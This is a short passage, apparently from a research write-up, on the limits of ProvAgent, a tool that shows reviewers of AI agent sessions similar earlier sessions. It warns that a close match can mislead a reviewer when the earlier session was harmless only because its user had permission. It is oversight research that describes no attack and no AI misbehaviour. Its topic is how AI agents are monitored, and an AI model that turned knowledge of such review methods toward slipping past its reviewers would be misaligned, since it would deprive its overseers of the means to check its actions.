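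ProvAgent's results don't show how much time this would save people reviewing agent sessions, or whether it would improve their decisions. A close match could even mislead a reviewer, since the earlier session may have been harmless only because its user had permission. The reviewer therefore needs to see the request, the user's permissions and the tool calls for both sessions.
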